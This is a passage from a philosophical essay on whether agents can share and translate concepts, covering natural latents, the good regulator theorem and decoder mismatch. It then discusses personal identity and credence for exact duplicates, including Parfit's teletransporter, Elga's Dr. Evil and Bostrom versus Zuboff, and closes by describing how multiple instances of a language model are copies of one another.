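*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) accepts much of this framework but argues that Davidson equivocates when he moves from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative conceptual schemes". Davidson's argument also gives little reassurance to an agent trying to understand another, for the simpler reason that it concerns what we could recognise as a language. A weather-forecasting program may have an internal variable that corresponds to no English word, and its forecasts will be just as accurate whether or not anyone recognises the variable as a concept. The local failures of translation that Davidson discusses can also be serious if a decision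 depends on the untranslatable part. It would help to know which concepts are sure to translate.

### Concepts that are sure to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical answer for agents that reason with probabilities. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without being one of the observations itself. Suppose Ann and Ben see many pairs of sealed envelopes. Both envelopes in a pair contain a card of the same colour, red or blue, and each card also has its own random number on it. The pair's colour satisfies two conditions:

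1. Mediation. Once you know the latent variable, neither part of the world tells you anything more about the other. If you know that the cards are red, the number on the first card tells you nothing about the second.
2. Redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable. You can learn the colour by opening either envelope.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their theorem assumes that Ann and Ben give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in the two parts, that they agree on how to divide the world into those parts, and that each has a latent variable satisfying mediation. If Ann's variable is also redundant, it is a function of Ben's, whatever Ben's variable is. Ben can therefore always express what Ann means. When nothing is approximate, the proof is short:

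1. Fix any value of Ben's variable. Given that value, the contents of the two envelopes are independent, because his variable satisfies mediation.
2. Ann's variable can be read off either envelope, so the two readings always agree.
3. Two independent readings can always agree only if neither of them varies.
4. So each value of Ben's variable goes with exactly one value of Ann's.

No other kind of variable comes with this guarantee. Ben might simply use the full contents of the first envelope as his variable. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows what is in the first envelope can't learn any more about the second by opening the first. He could also use the contents of the second envelope. If Ann's variable has to be a function of Ben's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from either envelope, which is the redundancy condition.

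The guarantee applies in only one direction. If Ben's variable includes the number on the first card, he can express Ann's colour but she can't express his number. When both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, so a two-column dictionary is enough to translate between them. High functional similarity between Ann and Ben would make them more likely to share concepts, but the theorem applies even if their programs have nothing in common.

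Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't refute Quine. It guarantees that one agent can work out the value of the other's variable, but Quine's rival translations agree on all such values and differ only about what a word refers to. For example, "a rabbit is present" and "an undetached rabbit part is present" are always true together, so each is trivially a function of the other.

### A thousand rolls of a loaded die

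Few real quantities meet the two conditions exactly. Suppose Ann and Ben watch 1,000 rolls of a die and don't know how it is weighted. Ann's latent variable is the die's bias, meaning the chance of each face. Given the bias, the rolls are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy depends on how we divide the rolls. A single roll gives almost no information about the bias, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that the first 500 rolls and the last 500 will give nearly the same estimate. If the true chance of a six is 30%, the share of sixes in each half will usually be within about two percentage points of that.

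The approximate version of the theorem measures errors in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. Let ε₁ be the information the two parts still share once we know Ben's variable, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty that can remain about Ann's variable after we see only one of the parts. Then someone who knows Ben's variable has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Ann's.

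Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her note, mainly because of coins that are nearly fair. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so by the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the note. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

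Carol's note is easy to translate, but it isn't a natural latent. It doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time, so it fails to explain most of what the two batches have in common.

The die's bias has the opposite problem. Neither half of the rolls is enough to estimate it to many decimal places, so the exact bias isn't redundant. Ann could round the chance of a six to the nearest ten percentage points, and then both halves would usually give the same answer. But rounding weakens mediation. If the rounded chance is 30% and the first half has 34% sixes, the second half is more likely to be near 34% than near 26%, even given the rounded figure. Finer rounding improves mediation but weakens redundancy. So the bias is an approximate natural latent at best, and Ann and Ben should expect to agree about it only roughly.

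Now suppose Ben's variable is the size and position of a lump of lead inside the die. From this he can calculate the chance of each face, so he can express Ann's concept. But a small lump near one face might produce the same chances as a bigger lump closer to the centre. Ann has only one value for both, so she can't express the difference, though she can still predict the rolls as well as Ben can.

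### When the conditions fail

Sometimes there is no natural latent. Suppose each envelope contains a plain card, red half the time and blue half the time, and the two colours match in 90% of pairs. Ann thinks someone picks the first card by tossing a coin, then usually copies its colour for the second. Ben thinks someone picks the second card first. Ann's variable is the first card's colour and Ben's is the second's. Both variables satisfy mediation, and Ann and Ben make identical predictions. But if Ben uses his variable to guess Ann's, he is wrong 10% of the time.

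A better choice of variable wouldn't help. All four combinations of colours are possible, so only a constant can be worked out with certainty from either card, and a constant doesn't explain why the cards usually match. The approximate theorem hardly helps either, because it limits Ben's uncertainty to 0.94 bits, and he would have one bit if he knew nothing. Ben can resolve his uncertainty here by opening the first envelope, but he couldn't just look if Ann's variable were something hidden, like the lump of lead.

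Agents with little memory can also end up with different concepts because they keep different information. Möller and Polani (2023), in *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups*, simulated agents that start at one of 121 grid positions and move for 15 steps, with a sensor that points towards the centre. Each agent has only eight memory states, and the simulation adjusts the agent's rules so that its final memory state reveals as much as possible about where it started. One agent preserved 2.906 bits out of a possible 3. Its eight states stood for regions such as a triangle to the north or a diagonal strip to the north-east. Other agents preserved about as much information using different regions.

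Möller and Polani then calculated a common concept that preserves as much as possible of what the individual concepts contain, with a small penalty for extra detail. It was more symmetrical than most of the individual concepts. They could also rewire an agent to fit the common concept more closely without optimising it again from scratch. Rewiring makes the agents easier to compare, but it does so by changing what they remember. An agent still can't express something that only another agent has remembered. If one agent remembers only whether it started in the north or the south, and another only whether it started in the east or the west, each has one bit, and neither bit gives any information about the other.

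Wentworth and Lorell expect such mismatches to be uncommon where natural latents exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so an agent with limited memory has a reason to use it. They also note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies and adults already divide up the world in similar ways. Their expectation is plausible but not proven. Babies and adults also have similar brains, so their agreement may be weak evidence about agents of very different kinds.

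### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

So far Ann has known that Ben has a model and has asked what its variables mean. It may not be obvious that a simple machine has a model at all. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that a good regulator, which is anything that reliably keeps a system in an acceptable state, has to be a model of that system. By this they meant that the regulator's behaviour is a simplified version of the system's. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complicated. Researchers have also built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model.

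Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which applies to every good regulator under their definition. An agent is a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. By the theorem, an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its surroundings, updating them correctly in response to its sensor readings, and always believing that its goal is met.

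For example, suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then senses the new temperature, switches off at 21 degrees or more, switches on at 19 or less, and otherwise stays as it was. If it starts on at 20 degrees, the room will warm to 21, cool to 19, and repeat this cycle forever. The thermostat is on only at 19 or 20 degrees and off only at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore say that when the thermostat is on, it believes the room is at 19 or 20.

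These beliefs change as they should. Someone who believes the room is at 19 or 20, and then heats it for a minute, should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor now reads at least 21, the room must be at 21, and the thermostat switches off. In that state the observer takes the thermostat to believe "20 or 21", which is less precise but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget such details, as long as it never rules out a possibility that is consistent with its evidence.

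Another observer might describe the same thermostat differently. Suppose any temperature from 15 to 25 is acceptable. The second observer can consider every starting point from which the room stays in that range, and say that when the thermostat is on, it believes the room is between 15 and 24. This interpretation is as consistent as the first. Observers also choose where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as its goal.

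Observers can't interpret the thermostat however they like, though. No observer can consistently say that it believes the room is at exactly 19 whenever it is on, because a minute later the room is at 20 and the thermostat may still be on. Virgo and colleagues describe the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system, but say that the observer chooses among the interpretations.

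The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can say that the doorstop believes the door is in one of the acceptable positions, and that this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. They say much work remains on how to measure the difference. Without such a measure, we can infer very little about an agent's concepts from how well it regulates.

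Another reason not to read the theorem as a method of translation is that the observer states the thermostat's beliefs in degrees, for which the thermostat has no variable. If Ann interprets Ben this way, she describes his states using her own vocabulary for the world around him. That may be enough to predict him, but if she has no word for something his states depend on, the beliefs she attributes to him will leave it out.

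### A speaker with an unknown listener

When Ann talks to Ben, she may not know how he will interpret her signals, even if they have all the same concepts. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, calls this decoder mismatch and tests it with a simulation. The speaker has to get one randomly chosen symbol across to a listener, using an alphabet of four to eight symbols. The listener's decoder scrambles the alphabet, turning each symbol into another in a fixed way. The speaker knows a short list of possible decoders and learned to communicate with one of them, but now faces a different one. Before sending the real message, it may send a few test signals, or probes, to see how the listener decodes them.

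Bennett compares a speaker that assumes the old decoder, one that sends two random probes, one that chooses two probes to learn as much as possible, and one that knows the decoder. In a second version, Bennett draws the decoder at random from the list for every message, so it is sometimes the old one.

| Speaker | Success with a fixed new decoder | Success with a changing decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the old decoder | 18.5% | 28.2% |
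| Two random probes | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Two chosen probes | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| Knows the decoder | 96.1% | 95.9% |

The choice of probe matters because some signals reveal more than others. Suppose there are four possible decoders, and three of them leave the letter A unchanged. Sending A will probably rule out only one. If each of the four turns B into a different letter, sending B identifies the decoder at once.

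Two probes are enough in the simulation largely because the list of possible scramblings is short. If an eight-letter alphabet could be scrambled in any way, the speaker would know after two probes how to produce two of the letters and would have to guess among six signals for the rest. It would succeed only 37.5% of the time. The short list means that speaker and listener already have much in common, which is close to Davidson's point about the yawl.

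Bennett also proves a result for the smallest possible case, in which the speaker must send a single bit to a listener that is equally likely to take it literally or to reverse it. The speaker may send one probe first. If it can adjust its message to the response, it always succeeds, because it can send a 1, see whether the response is a 1 or a 0, and reverse its message if necessary. Otherwise, it succeeds at most half the time on average.

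He concludes that the speaker needs what he calls a second-order self, the second of three levels. A first-order self distinguishes what the agent did from what it observed. A second-order self represents how a listener interprets the agent. A third-order self lets the agent bind its own future choices in a way that others can see. In another of his simulations, about trust, free promises had no effect when agents had no reason to keep them. Agents that could pay to bind themselves, however, were trusted 44.2% of the time in the shortest games and 95% of the time in games five times as long.

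A speaker can win the one-bit game with a single bit of memory that records whether the listener reverses things, so the word "self" goes further than the game requires. Whether this bit counts as a self depends on Bennett's definitions, and he relies on earlier work for his arguments linking the hierarchy to consciousness. These are also toy simulations by a single author, who calls them deliberately minimal and notes that real channels can be richer or even hostile.

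Someone who only listens can mistake a message for noise, which is worse than misreading it. Suppose an observer thinks a signal is equally likely to come from a mind or to be noise. If every kind of mind the observer can think of would be at most a thousandth as likely as noise to produce that signal, then by a formula of Bennett's, the probability of a mind falls to 0.1% or less. The observer could be badly wrong, because the signal may come from a mind whose code the observer hasn't thought of. Efficiently compressed messages, for example, look like noise. Davidson thought it tempting, but too quick, to say that any evidence that we can't interpret something is also evidence that it isn't speech. An observer who follows Bennett's formula would reason in this way.

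### What talking can and can't change

Probing works when the speaker already has the right concept and only needs to find the signal for it. It can also settle many ordinary misunderstandings. If your friend calls every ketch a yawl and every yawl a ketch, you will realize the words are swapped after your friend names a few more boats.

If Quine is right that the translations "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" both fit everything the speaker could ever say or do, further conversation would not decide between them. This makes no practical difference to the linguist, because both translations always lead her to expect the same behaviour.

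A missing concept is a more serious limit. Ann can't express the difference between Ben's two lumps of lead, and watching another million rolls won't help her, because both lumps give the same chances. But Ben could put the die on a scale. The bigger lump makes it heavier, so Ann now has to explain a difference in weight that her model leaves out. She can add a variable for the lump if she has spare memory. Ben has then given her new evidence about the world as well as new words.

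If Ann's memory is full, she can learn the new concept only by giving up an old one. Wolpert's limit on intelligibility also comes from finite capacity, since two devices with finitely many questions can't each have a question for everything the other might ask and answer, however long they communicate. But they can choose which questions to keep. If Ann is only betting on the rolls, she has no reason to make room for the concept of the lump.

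## A person and an exact duplicate

A person and an exact duplicate have all the same concepts, but a sentence containing "I" can be true when one says it and false when the other does. Both may say "I was born in Leeds" when only one of them was, just as the two forked processes each reported being the parent.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter. He presses a button, and a scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record is sent by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and still has a cut on his lip from shaving that morning.

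Some years later Parfit presses the button again, but a new scanner records his cells without destroying them. He stays on Earth and can talk to his replica on Mars over an intercom. Then he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. The replica is healthy, loves Parfit's family and will finish his book. Parfit calls this the branch-line case. He seemed to be on Mars after the first trip, but now he seems to be on Earth and about to die, even though the machine on Mars did the same thing both times.

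### Two people with one past

Many philosophers have held that a person's identity over time consists in psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. The branch-line case makes trouble for them:

1. The man on Earth is psychologically continuous with the man who pressed the button. If continuity is enough for identity, he is that man.
2. The man on Mars is continuous with him in the same way, so he is that man too.
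3. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other. So the man on Earth is the man on Mars.
4. But one of them is dying and the other is healthy, so they are not the same man.

A person can be identical to only one person but psychologically continuous with several. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) make the same argument about a woman named Freya and conclude that our intuitions and language are poorly equipped for people who branch.

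Bernard Williams had used a similar argument in the 1950s. Suppose a man named Charles wakes up with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. His brother Robert could wake up in the same condition, and they can't both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that Charles would only resemble Fawkes, even if nothing happened to Robert, and that identity requires a continuous body. On this view, the first teletransporter kills its user, and in the branch-line case Parfit is the man on Earth.

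The main objection is that bodies could branch too. If people divided like amoebas, each half would be physically continuous with the original. Williams replied that anyone who traced a body's full history would discover the division, whereas someone comparing memories could easily miss a rival. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a rival should matter. If only the left half survived, we might well say it was the original person. Bodily continuity therefore seems to need the same extra condition as psychological continuity, that there is no rival.

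Parfit accepts such a condition, but whether a rival exists seems to him too trivial to decide whether someone's future is as good as survival or as bad as death. So he argues that what matters is the continuity, which the replica has, rather than identity. Jones and Müller quote his remark that "being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival". On this view, the dying man on Earth should find his death much less bad than he would without a replica.

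Parfit admits that this is hard for the dying man to accept. Mark Johnston raised a more general objection in the 1990s. Even if dividing is nearly as good as surviving, we may only need to extend our ordinary concern for ourselves to cover one strange case. It doesn't follow that identity is unimportant in everyday life, where identity and continuity always go together.

In 1976 David Lewis tried to keep both identity and continuity by treating a person as a series of stages, much as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Similarly, the man on Earth and the man on Mars are two people who shared all their stages until the scan. The shared stage is part of both men but identical to neither, so the argument above doesn't apply. For everyday purposes we would still count one man at the button, just as we count one road when we cross the shared stretch.

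On this account, how many people were in the room depends on what the scanner did later. Parfit also objected that Lewis hadn't shown how identity could be what matters. Suppose the man at the button hopes to survive. The hope belongs to both people, and one of them will be dead in a week. Lewis answered that a shared stage can't hope for the survival of one of them in particular, and can only hope something like "let at least one of us survive". The one who dies gets what he hoped for if the other lives, but that isn't what most people mean when they hope to survive.

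### Knowing everything except which one

If Lewis is right, the man at the button can already wonder which of the two people he is. In a 1979 paper, Lewis showed how someone could be unsure which person he is while knowing every fact about the world. He imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and one who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know every fact about their world, yet neither knows which mountain he is on or what he is throwing.

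The gods can be told apart by description, unlike Black's spheres. "The god on the tallest mountain" fits only one of them, but neither can tell whether it fits him. Lewis concluded that belief consists in ascribing properties to oneself. To believe that snow is white is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where snow is white. If one of the gods found out where he was, he would ascribe a further property to himself without learning anything new about the world.

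Robert Stalnaker replied in 1981 that the gods don't know everything. Two possible worlds could match in every describable way, except that the gods have changed places, and each god is unsure which of these worlds is real. This makes ignorance about oneself a kind of ignorance about the world, but it requires worlds that differ only in who is who.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

The example of the gods leaves open how confident someone in their position should be. Elga takes up this question with a story in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has created a duplicate, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's. Dup is therefore reading the same message.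 If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him.

If Dr. Evil reasons that he is safe on the moon and doesn't care what happens to duplicates, Dup can reason the same way, because he remembers the same evil childhood and has the same grounds for feeling safe. Elga compares this with another of Stalnaker's characters, O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier awakening, but that gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock, because he won't remember any earlier awakening at two o'clock either.

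Under Elga's principle of indifference, if several people or times in the same possible world are indistinguishable from the inside, someone in that state should give each an equal credence, or degree of belief. So Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is Dup, and Elga concludes that he ought to surrender.

The principle applies only within a single possible world, so it gives ordinary people no reason to take seriously the idea that they are brains in vats. A world where someone is a deluded brain is a different possible world from the one they believe in. But Elga retells Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who, while dusting brains in vats, notices that their experiences come from a program about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is sure that 99 of the brains are in exactly his state of mind, he should be 99% confident that he is one of them.

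### From coin tosses to equal credence

Elga argues for the principle with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance. Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night and which has no effect on the copying. He then makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes:

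1. His credence in heads should be 10%, the known chance.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should stay at 10%, because the toss had nothing to do with who he is.
3. Suppose he learned instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. His credence in heads should again stay at 10%.

Let x be his credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, his credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads is 0.1x, and his credence that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.9(1 − x). The third claim then says:

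0.1x / (0.1x + 0.9(1 − x)) = 0.1

The only solution is x = 1/2, so Al should think it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third claim. Elga supports it with a variation in which only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers put the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails, they put Al in one. Whoever wakes up then knows that the third claim's supposition is true. If waking were evidence for heads, Al could say with relief, "I made it!" But Elga thinks Al learns nothing about the coin from waking, because he knew beforehand that someone would wake up in just this state however it landed.

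Someone who doesn't already accept equal credence can resist this argument. Suppose Al thinks that anyone with his memories is 80% likely to be Al. When he wakes up in the coma version, his credence in heads should rise to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, because Al wakes up only if the coin lands heads. These beliefs are consistent. So the coin toss gives Al a reason to accept equal credence only if he finds the third claim convincing in its own right, and he rejects that claim because of the belief Elga wants to rule out.

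Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. A fair coin toss involves risk, because we know the chances. Dr. Evil has no known chance of being Dup. He only lacks evidence either way, and it isn't obvious that this should make him 50% confident that he is Dup. Weatherson also argues that indifference principles lead to incoherence in some paradoxical situations. They also have trouble with infinitely many duplicates. If each duplicate gets the same credence above zero, the total exceeds 100%, and if each gets zero, the total is zero, even though one is certain to be one of them.

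### Blackmail by duplication

If Elga is right, the Force can threaten Dr. Evil without being able to reach him, just by making a duplicate. But Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by keeping 300 brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him and each set to be tortured if it surrenders. On reading the message, he would be more than 99% confident that he was one of these brains, so he wouldn't surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga writes that he doesn't like to think the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

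The race makes the principle unappealing but doesn't clearly show that it is false. Elga separates what Dr. Evil should believe from what he should do, and the problem may be with what he does. Suppose Dr. Evil has firmly committed never to give in to threats of this kind, and the Force knows it. Any duplicate would have the same commitment, so the Force would gain nothing by making one. Dr. Evil can keep this commitment while accepting that he is as likely to be Dup as not.

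The threat also depends on him caring most about what happens to himself, like the selfish copies in Armstrong's examples. If he cared more about his plan than about his own safety, he could think there was a 50% chance that he was Dup and still refuse.

### Swapping the laboratories

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, derive equal credence without using a coin toss. They start by assuming that Dr. Evil's credence about which laboratory he is in shouldn't depend on irrelevant events elsewhere, such as what happens deep inside the Earth. They think Elga already assumes something like this when he treats the coin toss as irrelevant. Their stronger version adds that each laboratory's location in space and time doesn't matter either, as long as everything inside stays the same.

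Now suppose the two laboratories and their contents are physically identical, and imagine swapping them. By the stronger principle, Dr. Evil's credence that he is in the lunar laboratory should equal his credence, after the swap, that he is in the laboratory moved from the moon to Earth. But the swap changes nothing, because each laboratory is exactly like the one it replaces, so the laboratory now on Earth counts as the terrestrial laboratory. His credence that he is in the lunar laboratory must therefore equal his credence that he is in the terrestrial one.

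Sebens and Carroll admit that the proof is so quick that it may make readers suspicious of the principle. Someone who thinks the real Dr. Evil's history counts in his favour could reject the principle. The two laboratories match now, but only one contains a man who grew up as Dr. Evil, and the swap argument assumes that this is irrelevant. The proof also requires more than Elga's principle does, since the duplicates have to match physically as well as have the same experiences.

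The same approach recommends unequal credences in quantum physics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement splits the world into branches, with a copy of the observer in each. Suppose Alice's device measures a particle that is equally likely to be "up" or "down", and Bob then measures a second particle only if the first was up. There are now three branches, and Alice hasn't yet looked at her device. Counting copies would give "down" a credence of one third, but the standard rule of quantum mechanics gives it one half. Sebens and Carroll side with the standard rule, because Alice's credence was one half before Bob's measurement, and measuring another particle changes nothing about Alice or her device.

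### What physics leaves out

Dr. Evil wonders who he is after the duplication, while Jones and Müller ask what someone should expect before it. In their example, Freya goes to sleep in a laboratory, and a machine makes two of her. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Later the machine erases their memories of the rooms and merges them into one Freya.

Classical physics can describe every step, including the two copies and what each one sees. Jones and Müller argue that Freya still can't use it to work out how likely she is to see green. Any probability she chooses is consistent with everything an outside observer could measure, because in every run there is one Freya in each room. Working out a probability would first require a rule for which later person counts as "Freya", and classical physics contains no such rule.

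She couldn't settle the matter by experience either. If Freya and all her copies go through the duplication ten times without merging, there are 1,024 Freyas, each remembering a different sequence of colours. One remembers only green, and 252 remember five of each. We could average over all 1,024 and get one half, but Jones and Müller point out that deciding to average this way goes beyond physics. It amounts to adopting Elga's principle.

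Adding the principle has a drawback, because it can require two friends to assign different credences to the same coin toss. Suppose there are 1,000 laboratories, each with a copy of Freya and a copy of her friend Wigner, and someone tosses a fair coin in each. If the coin lands heads, a machine makes a second Freya in that laboratory, but not a second Wigner. Everyone then wakes up. About 1,000 Freyas are in laboratories with heads and about 500 in laboratories with tails, so each Freya should give tails a credence of one third. Each Wigner should give it one half, since the machine never duplicates him.

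If each Freya had learned her laboratory's number before the toss, she would have gained no information about the coin, so she should apparently still say one third. But then the other 999 laboratories don't matter, and the two friends should disagree even if there is only one laboratory and one coin. If heads leads to 99 Freyas in all, her credence in tails falls to 1% while Wigner's stays at 50%, even though both have the same information and use the same theory.

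Jones and Müller prove that three assumptions can't all be true here: Elga's principle, the assumption that the laboratory number makes no difference, and a rule that allows people with the same theory and information to adopt each other's conclusions. They also note that the disagreement looks less strange if Freya is asking whether she will find herself in a world where the coin shows heads, and Wigner is asking the same about himself. This makes it natural to give up the third assumption, but then Freya and Wigner can no longer pool their beliefs about a coin they can both see.

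### One experience or two

So far we have assumed that two duplicates have two experiences, a view the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends. He separates it from the question of whether there are two persons, since one person could perhaps have two identical experiences at once.

Bostrom's ethical argument begins with a brain in severe pain. If identical brains share a single experience, copying this brain adds no pain, so there is no objection to it on those grounds. Bostrom finds that implausible. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, because every possible state of a human brain would then occur somewhere. If identical brains shared a single experience, every possible pain would already exist, so nobody could cause or prevent any.

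He also argues that counting identical experiences as one would undermine science. Suppose the radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, most astronomers who measure it get 2.7, but a few get a faulty reading of 3.1. We can trust a reading of 2.7 because correct readings are much more common. If identical experiences counted as one, each possible experience would occur exactly once, whatever the true temperature, and readings of 3.1 would be just as common as readings of 2.7.

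These arguments show that the rival view has consequences that are hard to accept. They don't directly show that there are two experiences, and the rival view's defenders could look for another way to count, for instance by giving more moral weight to a pain that occurs in more brains. Bostrom expects such repairs to be less natural than counting two experiences.

If there are two experiences, we can ask when the second one starts. Assume that a computer made of copper wires would have experiences if it ran the right program. An engineer imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire, slides a thin sheet of insulation in along it, and then pulls the two halves apart. The result is two computers running the same program. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and moving the insulated halves apart only changes their positions, so Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins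 with the insulation. Before the insulation goes in, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half could respond separately to different inputs, even if the two never receive different ones.

An engineer could also insulate only part of the computer. Splitting a single logic gate would not duplicate any experience, because a gate is too simple to have one. But Bostrom says that if the insulated part is big enough to support some experience by itself, only that portion of the experience is duplicated. He also argues that a computer with unreliable parts could, in a sense, produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

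Zuboff, in *One Self*, reaches the opposite conclusion with an argument he first thought of as a schoolboy in 1961. Suppose your brain and an exact duplicate lie at opposite ends of a table, and a scientist gives both the same stimulation. The scientist then swaps a quarter of your brain with the matching quarter of the duplicate, so quickly that neither brain's activity changes. Surely you haven't moved to the other end of the table. The second, third and fourth swaps seem no different from the first, so you still haven't moved. But the result is the same as if the scientist had picked up the two whole brains and switched them, and in that case you would have moved.

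Zuboff doubts that the history of the exchange could make such a big difference. He infers that there was only ever one experience and one subject, present in both places. On this view, an experience is like a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has one novel and one Huck, and burning one copy doesn't harm the novel or Huck.

Bostrom replies that two streams of experience are enough to explain the case. There is always one stream at each end of the table, whether we say that the brains have moved or that they have exchanged their matter. History can also matter more than Zuboff allows. If two football clubs trade players one at a time until each has the other's whole team, each club is still in its own town. If the clubs swap towns instead, the players end up in the same places, but each club is now in the other's town.

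Zuboff also claims that all conscious beings are one person. On the ordinary view, he says, your existence required an incredible series of coincidences, including the right sperm cell reaching the egg in every generation of your ancestors. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence required no luck. He compares your existence to a thousand coins all lying heads up, which would be strong evidence that each coin has two heads. But on the ordinary view, it is no surprise that somebody exists and can wonder about this. The argument works only if "I exist" is evidence of something more than somebody's existence, and philosophers dispute how to use such first-person evidence in the cases of Al and Freya.

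### What a person can infer about a duplicate

The problem of other minds is how anyone can know that other people have experiences. A traditional answer, associated with John Stuart Mill, relies on analogy. When a needle pricks Ann, she feels pain and winces. When one pricks Ben, he winces too, so she infers that he also feels pain. The usual objection is that Ann is generalising from a single case, her own.

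With an exact duplicate, Ann may not need the analogy. Suppose there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Then if Ann is in pain and her duplicate is in the same physical state, the duplicate is also in pain, and the pain feels the same. This holds whether we count one experience, as Zuboff does, or two, as Bostrom does.

Ann can't test the premise by looking into the duplicate's mind. David Chalmers argues that a physical duplicate with no experiences is conceivable, and that experience is therefore something beyond the physical. But he thinks that in our world, laws of nature link experiences to physical states. That is enough for Ann's inference if the same laws apply to her and her duplicate.

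The inference works better for how things feel than for what someone knows. Dr. Evil remembers his childhood, while Dup only seems to remember it. When both think "I am on the moon", only Dr. Evil is right. These differences come from their histories and surroundings, which can differ even when their brains match.

The deduction no longer applies if the brains differ physically at all. The premise rules out a mental difference without a physical one, but it allows a small physical difference to make a large mental one, so Ann needs to know which differences matter. A different hair colour presumably has no effect on pain, but a change in one gene can leave a person unable to tell red from green.

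Her own past can help her guess what a slightly different duplicate experiences. Her brain has changed since last year, yet needles still seem to hurt about as much. If she once saw the green room, she can guess what it is like for a duplicate in it now. The more another being differs from her, the less she can rely on her own experience, so she can be more confident about an identical twin than about a stranger, and more confident about a stranger than about an octopus. For a duplicated software agent running on silicon, she would also need to assume that experience depends on the computation and not on the material that carries it out.

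Ann can know exactly what her duplicate feels and still not know whether the duplicate is her. Suppose the two wake up in matching rooms, and a doctor announces that the woman in the left-hand room will get a painful injection at noon. Ann knows how the injection will feel. She also knows how frightened the other woman is, because she is exactly as frightened herself. The other woman knows all this too, and like Lewis's gods, neither can work out from it which room she is in. Zuboff would tell Ann that she will feel the injection in either case. Someone who believes there are two people and accepts Elga's principle would say she has an even chance of escaping it. Zuboff and this person could still agree completely about what will happen in each room at noon.

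## Several instances of one language model

Exact duplicates of a person exist only in thought experiments, but companies routinely run many copies of the same language model. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on text. Given a text, it calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The text so far, called the context, usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever runs the service, and may include notes from earlier conversations. An instance is one conversation in progress.

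The weights correspond to a program and the context to its internal state, so two instances with the same weights and the same context are exact copies. They rarely stay identical, because each draws its tokens at random separately. Suppose two copies have a 98% chance of drawing the same token at each step, as long as their texts still match. The chance that their answers are still identical is about 13% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 500. Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness, but small differences in how the chips do the arithmetic can still make the copies' texts differ.

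A user can also duplicate a conversation halfway through and continue it in two windows. If the user then asks both instances which window is the original, they have the same information to answer with, like two forked processes that never receive fork's return value. Their answers may differ, but only because each instance samples its words randomly.

### Candidates for "the same agent"

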